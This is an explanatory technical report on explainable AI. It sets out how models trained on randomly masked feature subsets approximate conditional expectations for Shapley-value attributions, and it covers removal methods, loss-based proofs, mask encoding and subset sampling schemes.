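# Models trained on random feature subsets as approximations of conditional prediction

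## What does it mean to predict from only some of the inputs?

Most machine-learning models predict from a fixed list of inputs, called features. A model that estimates the risk of a stroke might use a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, while an image classifier uses the brightness of every pixel. Developers can also train a model on examples with some features hidden at random. This mask-trained model learns to predict from the features that remain visible. If the choice of what to hide does not depend on the data, its output approaches the average output over all cases that share the visible values. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the predictions of complex models, use this approximation to work out how much each feature matters to a prediction.

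Many methods for explaining a model's predictions remove a feature and measure how the prediction changes. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 such methods, including two of the most widely used, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. All 26 need the model's output for inputs with something missing, which most models cannot supply. A network that takes 784 pixels as input, for example, needs a value for every pixel before it can compute an output. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as "undefined on partial input". Each method therefore has to define what removing a feature means.

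### Three kinds of removal

A feature subset S is the set of features left visible, and x_S denotes their values. A mask M represents S as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each visible feature. For example, with three features, S = {1, 3} corresponds to M = (1, 0, 1). The conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] is the average output of a model f over all inputs that share the visible values, weighted by how often those inputs occur in the data.

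Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the common kinds of removal as one formula. Keep the visible values, fill the hidden places with replacement values Z from some distribution q, and average the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z)], with Z drawn from q.

The value function, v, assigns a number to each feature subset. The kinds of removal differ only in q. Baseline removal inserts a fixed value, such as zero or a grey pixel. Marginal removal draws the replacement values from the data without regard to the visible ones, in practice by copying them from other rows of the dataset. Conditional removal draws them from the cases that share the visible values, so v(S) is exactly the conditional expectation.

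A toy example shows how much the three can differ. Two features, each 0 or 1, usually agree: P(0,0) = P(1,1) = 0.4 and P(0,1) = P(1,0) = 0.1. The model, f(x) = x2, ignores the first feature. The input to explain is x = (1,1), for which f returns 1. x2 is then hidden, leaving only x1 = 1 visible.

| Removal | Replacement for x2 | Calculation | v({1}) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | always 0 | f(1,0) | 0 |
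| Marginal | 1 in half of all cases (0.4 + 0.1) | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 1 in four fifths of the cases with x1 = 1 (0.4 / 0.5) | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |

The 0 in the first row reflects little more than the choice of baseline, since a baseline of 1 would have given 1. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows how arbitrary such results can be, using a linear model with gender among its inputs. With an all-zeros baseline, the score for being male is 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, even though both versions of the model make the same predictions.

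The 0.5 is the expected value of x2 when x1 is unknown. The 0.8 takes into account the information x1 carries about x2. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an explanation should give x1 any credit for that information when f never uses x1. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that only conditional removal is consistent with the axioms of probability, while defenders of marginal removal want a description of what the model computes.

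### The out-of-distribution objection

Baseline and marginal removal can both produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on, so training did not constrain its output for them. In an example from *LIME-LLM* (2026), deleting words from "The movie was bad" leaves a classifier to score "movie bad". Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if an analyst shuffles the pregnancy column in a dataset that also records gender, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give retired children as another example and include SHAP among the methods at risk of producing such inputs.

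The toy example shows only part of the problem, because all four combinations occur in the data and f has a definite formula everywhere. Even so, given x1 = 1, marginal removal puts half of the weight on (1,0), which makes up only a fifth of such cases. If the two features always agreed, (1,0) would never occur, but marginal removal would still give it half of the weight.

Hooker and Mentch measured how much this distorts importance scores in a simulation where they knew the features' true weights. The output was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and the first two were strongly correlated with each other (a correlation parameter of 0.9). They trained several kinds of model and scored each feature by shuffling its column and recording the rise in error, which is marginal removal of one feature at a time. In random forests and neural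 networks, the two correlated features scored higher than the other three of equal weight, and often higher than a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order, as did every kind of model when all the features were independent.

The objection therefore applies only if the features depend on one another and the model is flexible enough to predict badly where it has no data. If the features are independent, the visible values carry no information about the hidden ones, so marginal and conditional removal give the same result. And a linear model of a linear process extrapolates correctly even when the features are dependent.

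Frye and colleagues found a case in which the replacement values distort the explanations even though the model behaves well. They generated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of a single hidden 0 or 1. In 1% of the cases, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector trained on these data found the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation of any outlier should rank those five features highest. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal splices two data points together, which breaks the agreement among the features and so creates outliers. The detector was arguably right to flag them, and the fault lay in the inputs it was given.

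For images, the trouble comes mostly from baseline removal. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tuned a standard image network to recognise brain tumours in scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, its output flipped from "tumor" to "healthy" with the tumour still in view. The errors consistently leaned towards "healthy", a distortion that researchers call missingness bias. They usually measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how far the distribution of classes predicted on masked inputs is from the distribution predicted on intact ones. The problem extends beyond scans. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that common neural classifiers for images and tables are badly miscalibrated on the altered inputs that explanations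 use, so the probabilities they give do not match how often they are right.

Sridhar and colleagues also found that fitting one linear layer to the unchanged model's outputs on masked inputs consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as retraining. They conclude that the bias is often superficial, which may be true of the overall lean towards one class. But the extra layer receives only the model's outputs, so it cannot restore visible evidence that those outputs have lost.

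Lin and colleagues state the objection mathematically. If two models agree on every realistic input, they must also agree on every feature subset under conditional removal, because it averages only over realistic inputs. They can differ under baseline or marginal removal, where the result depends partly on the models' outputs for unrealistic inputs.

### From subsets to a score for each feature

A value function gives one number per subset of features, but the user of an explanation usually wants one number per feature. The most common way to convert one to the other is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1953. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which group S of employees comes to work. The employees arrive one by one, and each gets credit for the change in profit when they arrive. An employee's Shapley value is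 the average of this credit over all possible orders of arrival. In an explanation, the features replace the employees and the prediction replaces the profit.

With D for the set of all d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i(v) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of D that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of the d! orders in which exactly the features of S come before i. With three features, for instance, feature 1 comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. It comes second, after feature 2 or after feature 3, in a sixth of them each. The weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {2}, 1/6 for {3} and 1/3 for {2, 3}.

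The formula uses v(S) for every subset S, and d features have 2^d subsets. There are four in the toy example, 1,024 for ten features, and about 10^236 for a small image of 784 pixels. Practical methods sample some subsets and estimate the rest of the sum, but they still need v(S) for each subset they sample.

### Why conditional removal is hard, and how to estimate it

For baseline removal, computing v(S) takes a single run of the model, and for marginal removal it takes an average over some rows of the dataset. Conditional removal needs the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, which is typically unknown. In the toy example, we can calculate it from the four given probabilities. With a few yes-or-no features, we can still sample from it by drawing rows that match the visible features, as Frye and colleagues did with a drug-use survey that had ten such features.

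Counting exact matches becomes unreliable when features take many values. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the data will have exactly that height, so the average may include only that person. Accepting everyone within 0.025 feet helps, but it requires a definition of similarity for every feature, and when many features are visible, even near matches become scarce. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that Shapley values based on conditional expectations are highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive scores.

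The alternative is to fit a model that interpolates between the observed cases. One way is to train a separate model for each subset, using only the visible features. Frye and colleagues did this for the drug survey, with 1,024 random forests. If such models learn from the true labels, as theirs did, they have no direct connection with f, the model being explained, and Chen and colleagues hesitate to call the result an explanation of it. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this problem by fitting to the outputs of f.

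Using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, also avoids most of the training. TabPFN accepts a new table as part of its input and makes predictions without retraining. For a shellfish dataset with eight features, this took about four minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for the best earlier method, though the new runs had the advantage of a graphics processor. With 14 features, and so 16,384 subsets, it still took about three days.

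A second approach is to train a generative model to fill in plausible hidden values for any set of visible ones. To estimate v(S), one fills the gaps many times, runs f on each completed input and averages the outputs. The same generative model can serve every predictor built on that dataset. But each estimate requires many runs of f, and it is difficult to check whether the generated values are right for an exponential number of subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of keeping inputs realistic, since doing so requires an additional model that someone must also verify.

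The remaining option is a single model trained on random masks. If developers fit it to the true labels Y, it is a masked predictor and approximates E[Y | x_S] or, for classes, the probabilities p(Y | x_S). If they fit it to the outputs of an existing model f, it is a surrogate and approximates E[f(X) | x_S]. Only the surrogate can explain an existing model. Both return an estimate in one pass, without sampling hidden values. In experiments by Frye and colleagues, the surrogate needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations as their generative model to reach the same statistical precision.

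For the toy model, a perfect surrogate returns x2 whenever x2 is visible. When x2 is hidden, it returns 0.8 if x1 = 1 is visible, 0.2 if x1 = 0 is visible and 0.5 if nothing is. Its developers may well replace a hidden feature with zero, as in baseline removal, but Covert and colleagues explain that the surrogate has been trained to treat that zero as a missing value. To distinguish a hidden feature from one that really is zero, the surrogate's input must also include the mask or some other sign of what is missing. Given the numbers (1, 0), for example, the surrogate has to return 0 if x2 is visible and 0.8 if x2 is hidden.

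## Why does training on random masks give the conditional expectation?

When only x1 = 1 is visible, the surrogate for the toy model should return 0.8. No training example contains that number, because the target is f(x) = x2, which is always 0 or 1. The surrogate settles on 0.8 because it has to give the same answer for all inputs that look alike to it. Among the cases with x1 = 1, the target is 1 in four fifths and 0 in the rest, so a prediction c has an average squared error of

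0.8(1 − c)² + 0.2c² = (c − 0.8)² + 0.16.

The error is smallest at c = 0.8, and the 0.16 is the same whatever the surrogate predicts. The general proof repeats this calculation for every feature subset. Covert and colleagues give this proof for masked predictors and for surrogates in an appendix to *Explaining by Removing*.

### The proof for true labels

A masked predictor g learns from pairs of an input X and a label Y. For each pair, the training program draws a mask M, hides the features that M marks with a zero, and uses a loss function ℓ to measure how far the prediction is from the label. Training looks for the g with the smallest average loss,

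L(g) = E[ℓ(g(X_M, M), Y)],

where X_M stands for the visible values and the average runs over both the data and the masks.

Now group this average by mask. Let p(S) be the probability that the mask shows exactly the features in S, and let g_S(x_S) be the prediction in that case. Then

L(g) = Σ p(S) × E[ℓ(g_S(X_S), Y) | M shows S],

where the sum runs over all subsets. Suppose that the mask is independent of the data, as when a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. The cases that receive any given mask are then a random sample of all cases, so the condition makes no difference and we can drop it:

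L(g) = Σ p(S) × E[ℓ(g_S(X_S), Y)].

This is a weighted sum of 2^d ordinary training losses, one for each subset. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a similar proof for a masked predictor used to score explanations. They treat the network as a collection of separate functions, one per subset, with the mask determining which one produces the output. If the network can adjust each function without changing the others, the sum is smallest when every term is as small as possible. The weights p(S) do not change the solution, as long as none is zero.

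It remains to find the best g_S for a single subset. For squared error, let μ_S = E[Y | X_S] and write the error Y − g_S as (Y − μ_S) + (μ_S − g_S). Squaring it gives

(Y − g_S)² = (Y − μ_S)² + 2(Y − μ_S)(μ_S − g_S) + (μ_S − g_S)².

Among cases with the same visible values, μ_S − g_S is a constant and Y − μ_S averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. On average, therefore,

E[(Y − g_S)²] = E[Var(Y | X_S)] + E[(μ_S − g_S)²].

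The variance term does not depend on the model, and the other term is zero only if g_S equals μ_S, so the best masked predictor returns E[Y | x_S].

For classification, g_S(y | x_S) is the predicted probability of class y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log g_S(Y | X_S), which is large when the model has given the true class a low probability. Averaged over the cases that share x_S, it equals

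−Σ p(y | x_S) log g_S(y | x_S) = H(p(· | x_S)) + KL(p(· | x_S) ‖ g_S(· | x_S)),

where the sum runs over the classes. H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label still is once we know x_S, and again the model cannot change it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The best masked predictor therefore returns p(y | x_S). As Covert and colleagues note, the same holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose average only the true probabilities minimise.

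### The proof for a surrogate

A surrogate has f(X) as its target in place of Y. The squared-error argument never relied on Y being a label, so it carries over unchanged:

E[(f(X) − g_S)²] = E[Var(f(X) | X_S)] + E[(E[f(X) | X_S] − g_S)²].

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) derive this split in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. The variance is the irreducible part of the loss and measures how much f varies among inputs that share the same visible features. The rest is the surrogate's own error. When every feature is visible, the irreducible part is zero, because x determines f(x). A masked predictor's irreducible loss can be above zero even then, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

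*Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) describes the same result geometrically. It treats random quantities as vectors and the mean squared difference between two of them as their squared distance. The conditional expectation is then the perpendicular projection of f(X) onto the set of all functions of the visible features, and the split of the loss follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

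In the toy example, we can calculate both parts for every subset and compare the surrogate with baseline removal (again with zeros) and marginal removal.

| Visible features | Best prediction | Irreducible part | Extra error, marginal removal | Extra error, baseline removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x1 | 0.8 if x1 = 1, 0.2 if x1 = 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
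| x2 | x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all four masks are equally likely, a perfect surrogate has an average loss of (0.25 + 0.16) / 4, or about 0.10, compared with about 0.13 for marginal removal and 0.25 for baseline removal. Revealing x1 lowers the irreducible loss from 0.25 to 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the best prediction, which is either 0.2 or 0.8 depending on x1.

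The irreducible part is the same for every method, so the squared loss ranks methods by their distance from the conditional expectation even when that expectation is unknown. Frye and colleagues proposed using the loss to compare methods, and Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) include it in *shapr*, their software package for conditional Shapley values. They point out that the loss cannot be used to tell how much the best method could still improve, because the irreducible part is usually unknown. Frye and colleagues' drug-use survey is an exception, since averaging over matching rows gave a practical optimum of 0.0436. A surrogate with a loss near 0.0436 is almost perfect, even though that loss is well above zero.

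For a classifier, f(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to class y, and the surrogate can minimise the divergence KL(f(· | X) ‖ g_S(· | X_S)). The only part of it that depends on the surrogate is −Σ f(y | X) log g_S(y | X_S). Among inputs with the same visible values, the logarithm stays the same, so we can average f first. Write f̄_S(y) for that average, E[f(y | X) | X_S]. This leaves −Σ f̄_S(y) log g_S(y | x_S), which is the expression from the proof for labels with f̄_S in place of p. The best surrogate therefore returns the average of the model's probabilities. The full split has the same form as before:

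E[KL(f ‖ g_S)] = E[KL(f ‖ f̄_S)] + E[KL(f̄_S ‖ g_S)].

Here the irreducible part is the average divergence between the model's output and f̄_S. In practice, developers can instead use the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. It differs from the divergence only by the entropy of f's output, so the same predictions minimize both.

### When the two targets coincide

The two targets, E[Y | x_S] and E[f(X) | x_S], are equal for every subset if f is itself the true conditional expectation, f(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The reason is the law of iterated expectations, which states that averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once:

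E[f(X) | X_S] = E[E[Y | X] | X_S] = E[Y | X_S].

For classification, the condition is that f(y | x) equals the true probability p(y | x). No other model satisfies the equality for every subset, because the full feature set is one of the subsets, and for that subset the equality is f(x) = E[Y | X = x].

For an imperfect model, subtracting one target from the other gives

E[f(X) | x_S] − E[Y | x_S] = E[f(X) − E[Y | X] | x_S].

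The gap is thus the average error of f over the cases that share the visible values. Suppose, for example, that the label in the toy data always equals x1. The model f(x) = x2 is then right in 80% of cases. If only x1 = 1 is visible, a masked predictor returns 1, because x1 determines the label, while a surrogate returns 0.8. If only x2 = 1 is visible, the masked predictor returns 0.8 and the surrogate returns 1. With nothing visible, both return 0.5, because f is too high as often as it is too low.

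Frye and colleagues compared the two targets on real data from the drug survey. They calculated importance scores for the whole dataset from their separately trained random forests, and also by applying conditional removal to a single forest trained on all ten features. The two sets of scores agreed. This suggests that the single forest was close to the true probabilities, although scores for a whole dataset can also agree when errors in individual predictions cancel out.

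### What the proof assumes

The result holds exactly under five conditions:

1. The mask is independent of the features and the label. If it is not, the best prediction becomes E[Y | x_S, M], which also uses whatever the choice of mask reveals about the case.
2. Every subset has a nonzero probability. If p(S) = 0, the loss places no constraint on g_S, and the output for that subset is a by-product of training on the others.
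3. The model has enough capacity to represent the best function for every subset, and can tell from its input which features are hidden. Otherwise the subsets compete, and the model fits those with large p(S) at the expense of the rest.
4. The data are unlimited, so that averages over the training set equal averages over the population.
5. The loss is squared error or, for probabilities, cross-entropy or another strictly proper scoring rule.

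The proof also applies to the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the optimisation routine, the form of f and the flexibility of the fitted model among the influences on accuracy.

The conditions on capacity and data conflict in practice. With a finite dataset, the model with the lowest possible training loss returns the average over the training rows with exactly the same visible values. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) objects that a large surrogate network converges to that average rather than to the true conditional expectation. As with exact matching, the average may include only one case. A useful surrogate must therefore be smooth enough, or its training must stop early enough, to pool similar cases. The proof does not cover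 this pooling, so only tests on new data can show whether it works.

Training can also include only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, even for a small image, although each may have a nonzero probability. The mathematical argument treats the functions g_S as separate, but a real network computes them all with the same weights. Jullum and colleagues count this as an advantage over separate models, since learning the regression for one subset can improve the regressions for similar subsets. But for most subsets, the network's accuracy depends on how well it generalises from others.

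### Other losses and other targets

Another choice of loss can produce a different summary of the same cases. Absolute error gives the median. With x1 = 1 visible in the toy example, the average absolute error of a prediction c between 0 and 1 is

0.8(1 − c) + 0.2c = 0.8 − 0.6c,

which is smallest at c = 1. A surrogate trained this way would return 1 for the input (1,1) whether x2 was visible or not, so hiding x2 after x1 would appear to have no effect. With nothing visible, the average error is 0.5 for every c from 0 to 1, so there is no single best prediction.

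The scale of the target also matters. Many classifiers compute log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then convert them to a probability p. A surrogate fitted to log-odds with squared error learns the conditional expectation of the log-odds, and converting this back does not give the average probability. Suppose the toy model returned 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0. With x1 = 1 visible, the average probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794. The two log-odds are about 4.6 and −4.6, and their weighted average is 2.76, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. The results differ because outputs near 0 or 1 have extreme log-odds, which strongly affect the average.

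Reversing the divergence has the same effect. A surrogate that minimises KL(g_S ‖ f) instead of KL(f ‖ g_S) averages the logarithms of the model's probabilities, then exponentiates and rescales the results to sum to one. In this example it again returns 0.94. Log-odds can be a reasonable target for someone who wants to explain them, but converting the surrogate's output to a probability does not generally give p(y | x_S), even if f is perfect.

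If the surrogate is instead trained on f's decisions, with a target of 1 when f exceeds one half and 0 otherwise, minimizing squared error makes it estimate the probability that f exceeds one half given x_S. For example, if f always returned 0.6, the surrogate would always return 1.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers used regression to avoid computationally intensive averages before explainable AI existed. Richman and Wüthrich trace the idea to the pricing of American options, contracts that the holder can exercise at any time before they expire. The holder's decision depends on the expected payoff from waiting, given current prices. Simulating many possible futures from every possible price would take too long, so Carriere, Longstaff and Schwartz, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proposed fitting a regression to simulated payoffs, called least squares Monte Carlo.

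To measure feature importance, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) fitted a separate linear model to each subset of features and divided the credit among the features with Shapley values. Štrumbelj and colleagues (2009) also trained a model for each subset, but to explain individual predictions. Such models learn only from the labels, but Covert and colleagues show that if every model is optimal, they perform conditional removal on the model trained on all the features. This follows from the law of iterated expectations.

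Other researchers trained single networks to answer many conditional queries. Douglas and colleagues (2017) developed a "universal marginalizer", which estimates the distributions of unobserved variables given any set of observed ones. Belghazi and colleagues (2019) trained a network to generate values for any group of features given any other, using masks that marked which features were available and which were wanted. Frye and colleagues cite both as possible ways to build a generative model for conditional removal.

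Richman and Wüthrich reached a similar design from finance. Cheridito and colleagues had already used neural networks for the regression in least squares Monte Carlo, but only for one fixed set of visible features. Richman and Wüthrich added random masks to extend the method to all subsets at once.

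## How are the masks drawn and shown to the model?

To train a surrogate, a developer has to decide how to mark hidden features, how often to draw each subset and which network to start from. The training loop itself is short:

1. Take a batch of complete inputs and run the existing model f on them. Its outputs are the targets. For a masked predictor, the targets are the true labels instead.
2. Draw a mask for each input without regard to its values.
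3. Remove the values of the features that the mask hides, and mark those features as hidden.
4. Run the surrogate on the masked inputs and compute the loss between its outputs and the targets.
5. Adjust the surrogate's weights to lower the loss.
6. Repeat with new batches and new masks until the loss on a separate validation set stops falling.

When there are only a few features, a developer can use every subset instead of drawing subsets at random. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* describes a version that copies each training row once for every subset except the empty and the full one, whose values are easy to compute directly. The result is an ordinary table, so any regression method can learn from it, including random forests. But 1,000 rows become 254,000 with eight features and 65,534,000 with 16.

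### Marking a feature as hidden

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Most networks need a number in every input position, and the obvious replacement for a hidden value is zero. Suppose a developer trains the toy surrogate this way, hiding each feature on the flip of a fair coin and giving no other sign of what is hidden. The network can then receive the numbers (1,0) in three ways, all with x1 visible:

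| True input | x2 | Probability | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | hidden | 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | hidden | 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 | 0 |
| (1,0) | visible | 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 | 0 |

The network has to give the same answer for all three, and the best one is the average target, 0.1 / 0.15 = 2/3. This is never right, since the answer should be 0.8 if x2 is hidden and 0 if it is visible. The input (0,0) is even more ambiguous, since it can arise under any of the four masks. The network learns to return 0.25 for it, although the correct output with nothing visible is 0.5.

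A larger network or more data would not help, because the input lacks the necessary information. The average loss is about 0.15, compared with 0.10 for a perfect surrogate. Even marginal removal, which requires no training, has a lower loss of 0.13.

The simplest remedy is to replace hidden values with a number that never occurs in the data. Frye and colleagues used −1, so (1,−1) means x2 is hidden and (1,0) means x2 is zero. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which trains a network to output Shapley values in one pass, also uses a value from outside the data for its surrogate. A value of −1 works for yes-or-no features and black-and-white pixels, but many datasets contain features rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and −1 is an ordinary value for those features.

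Another remedy is to keep the zeros and append the mask as extra inputs, which doubles the length of the input. The ambiguous (1,0) becomes (1,0,1,0) if x2 is hidden and (1,0,1,1) if it is visible. The network can then learn to treat a hidden feature differently from a visible zero, whatever values the features can take.

Medical records often have gaps before any masking begins. Hu, Lui and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock*, built a model that estimates each hour whether a heart patient in intensive care will develop cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. Each regular measurement comes with an indicator, 1 if the value is missing for that hour and 0 otherwise. To explain the model, they trained a second network on masked records, setting each hidden value to zero and its indicator to −1. The separate code for hidden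 values is useful because a gap can itself be informative, for instance if doctors order a test only when they are worried, so hiding a feature should conceal both the result and whether anyone took the measurement.

For a categorical feature, such as region or car brand, a developer can add one more category that means "hidden". Language models such as BERT do something similar when they replace a word with a special mask token.

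Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also leave hidden parts out altogether. They process the input as a series of tokens, and in a vision transformer each token is one patch of the image. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, used models that divide an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In each attention layer, every token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights are

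A = softmax(QKᵀ / √h),

where QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of tokens, h is a scaling constant, and softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. To hide patches, Covert and colleagues change this to

A = softmax((QKᵀ − (1 − S) · ∞) / √h),

where every row of the matrix S is the mask. The score of a hidden patch becomes minus infinity (in practice, a large negative number), so its weight is zero. For example, three patches with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Hiding the first patch changes the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, exactly as if the image had only two patches. The program has to do this in every layer, or information from a hidden patch could reach the prediction indirectly. The network can still tell which patches are missing, since each visible token carries its position in the image.

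Covert and colleagues also tried setting hidden patches to zero, which worked about as well after further training. Visible patches are harder to confuse with hidden ones here than in the toy example, because a colour patch of 16 × 16 pixels consists of 768 numbers and few patches of a photograph have zeros in all of them.

### How many features to show

If every subset has a nonzero probability p(S), the choice of probabilities does not change the ideal solution, but it does affect a real network with limited capacity and data. The zero-filled toy surrogate is an extreme case because it has to give one prediction for two subsets. Its prediction of 2/3 for (1,0) depends on drawing the masks by coin flips. If training showed no features, one feature or both features equally often, the prediction would be 4/7. A surrogate that can distinguish hidden features from zeros would learn 0.8 and 0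 in both cases.

Flipping a fair coin for each feature makes all subsets equally likely, but it favors medium-sized subsets because nearly all subsets are of medium size. With 196 patches, the number of visible patches averages 98 with a standard deviation of 7, so almost every mask shows between 77 and 119. Training therefore almost never includes an image with a quarter or fewer of its patches visible.

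The table compares fair coins with three alternatives, for 196 patches. C(d,k) is the number of subsets of size k.

| Method | Probability of subset S | 1 patch visible | 49 or fewer visible | 98 visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coins | 1 / 2^d | almost never | less than one in a trillion | 5.7% |
| Uniform size | 1 / [(d + 1) C(d,\|S\|)] | 0.5% | 25.4% | 0.5% |
| Shapley weights | \|S\|! (d − \|S\| − 1)! / d!, among subsets without a given feature | 0.5% | 25.5% | 0.5% |
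| Shapley kernel | proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d,\|S\|) \|S\| (d − \|S\|)] | 8.6% | 41% | 0.2% |

For their vision transformers, Covert and colleagues draw a number uniformly from 0 to 196 and then pick that many patches at random. Frye and colleagues used the weights from the Shapley formula. For any given feature, these make all subset sizes from 0 to d − 1 equally likely, so the two methods hardly differ with this many patches. Both suit Shapley values, because the formula relies on small and large subsets as much as on medium ones. If a fair coin flip decided whether each patch was visible, the surrogate would rarely be trained on subsets with fewer than 77 or more than 119 visible patches, but these make up more than three quarters of the subsets the formula uses.

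The Shapley kernel gives the most weight to the smallest and largest subsets. Jethani and colleagues use it to train the surrogate in *FastSHAP* because they later draw subsets from the same distribution to train the network that learns the Shapley values. They aim to make the surrogate most accurate on the subsets they will use most. The kernel leaves out the empty and full subsets, for which its formula would divide by zero, so training on the kernel alone does not constrain the surrogate's output for either.

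*A Comparative Study* tests two networks, named after Frye and Olsen, that combine these options differently. The Frye network draws subsets with Shapley weights and replaces hidden values with a number that does not occur in the data. The Olsen network draws them by flipping a fair coin for each feature, replaces hidden values with zeros and appends the mask to the input. It also pairs each mask with its opposite. If one copy of an input shows features 1 and 3 out of five, a second copy with the same target shows 2, 4 and 5. This pairing makes training more stable.

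The Olsen network was the most accurate surrogate in several of the study's simulations. But the two networks also differ in architecture and optimisation, so it is unclear which difference helped. The result also doesn't establish whether fair coin flips are a good way to draw masks in general. The simulations had eight features and usually 1,000 training rows, so each of the 256 subsets came up several times in every pass through the data. With 196 patches there are about 10^59 subsets, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

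### Labels, fine-tuning or a separate network

A model trained from the start on masked inputs and true labels can predict from partial inputs without a surrogate. Covert and colleagues describe this as the more direct option, but it cannot be used to explain an existing model that was trained without masks.

The surrogate for such a model f starts as a copy of f and is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on masked images with f's original outputs as targets. The copy can already classify complete images, so it mainly has to learn to handle missing patches. Fine-tuning still took 50 passes through the data, twice as many as training the classifier. If each pass draws one mask per image, the surrogate is trained on any given image with only about 50 of its possible masks, and has to learn to handle the rest from other images.

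The third option is to train a separate surrogate model. This requires only the outputs of f, so f can be a random forest or a model whose weights are secret. The surrogate does not have to be a neural network either. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used neural networks or tree-based models both as f and as the surrogate. Frye and colleagues trained fairly small networks, with two hidden layers, but made up to 10,000 passes through the drug survey.

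Methods that pick out a few important features use both labels and surrogates. According to Covert and colleagues' survey *Explaining by Removing*, INVASE introduces missing features during model training, whereas L2X and REAL-X rely on a surrogate.

Not all networks called "surrogates" are trained on the same kind of target. Hu and colleagues use the term for their second network, which they trained on the patients' outcomes with the same loss as the original model. In this report's terms it is a masked predictor, and its training did not require it to match the risk scores it was meant to explain.

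Their loss also falls outside the proof. It rewards high scores for patients who develop shock and low scores for the others. In the simplest case, with one hour of data per patient, the loss is −r for a patient who develops shock and r for one who does not, where r is the score, between 0 and 1. If a share p of the patients with the same visible values develop shock, the average loss is

(1 − p)r − pr = (1 − 2p)r.

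This is smallest at r = 1 if p is above one half and at r = 0 if p is below one half, so the best score is not the probability p. Such a network may still rank patients well by risk, but we cannot read its output as a conditional expectation.

### Calibrating the two extremes

A surrogate should return f(x) when every feature is visible and the average output of f when none is. Every feature's Shapley value depends on both numbers, and these values add up to the difference between them, so an error in either number affects the whole explanation. But flipping a fair coin for each feature rarely produces the full or the empty subset. With nine features, each of these two subsets comes up once in 512 draws on average.

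Richman and Wüthrich developed a training procedure that gives both extremes more weight, and tested it on a model that predicts how often French drivers make insurance claims from nine features. They enter each training input three times:

- complete, with f(x) as the target;
- fully masked, with the average output of f as the target;
- masked by fair coins, with f(x) as the target.

They then shuffle the copies so that each batch contains all three kinds. The empty and full subsets now each make up just over a third of the training examples. The fully masked copies also have a steadier target than they would under random masking. In the toy example, their target would always be 0.5, instead of a mix of zeros and ones averaging 0.5.

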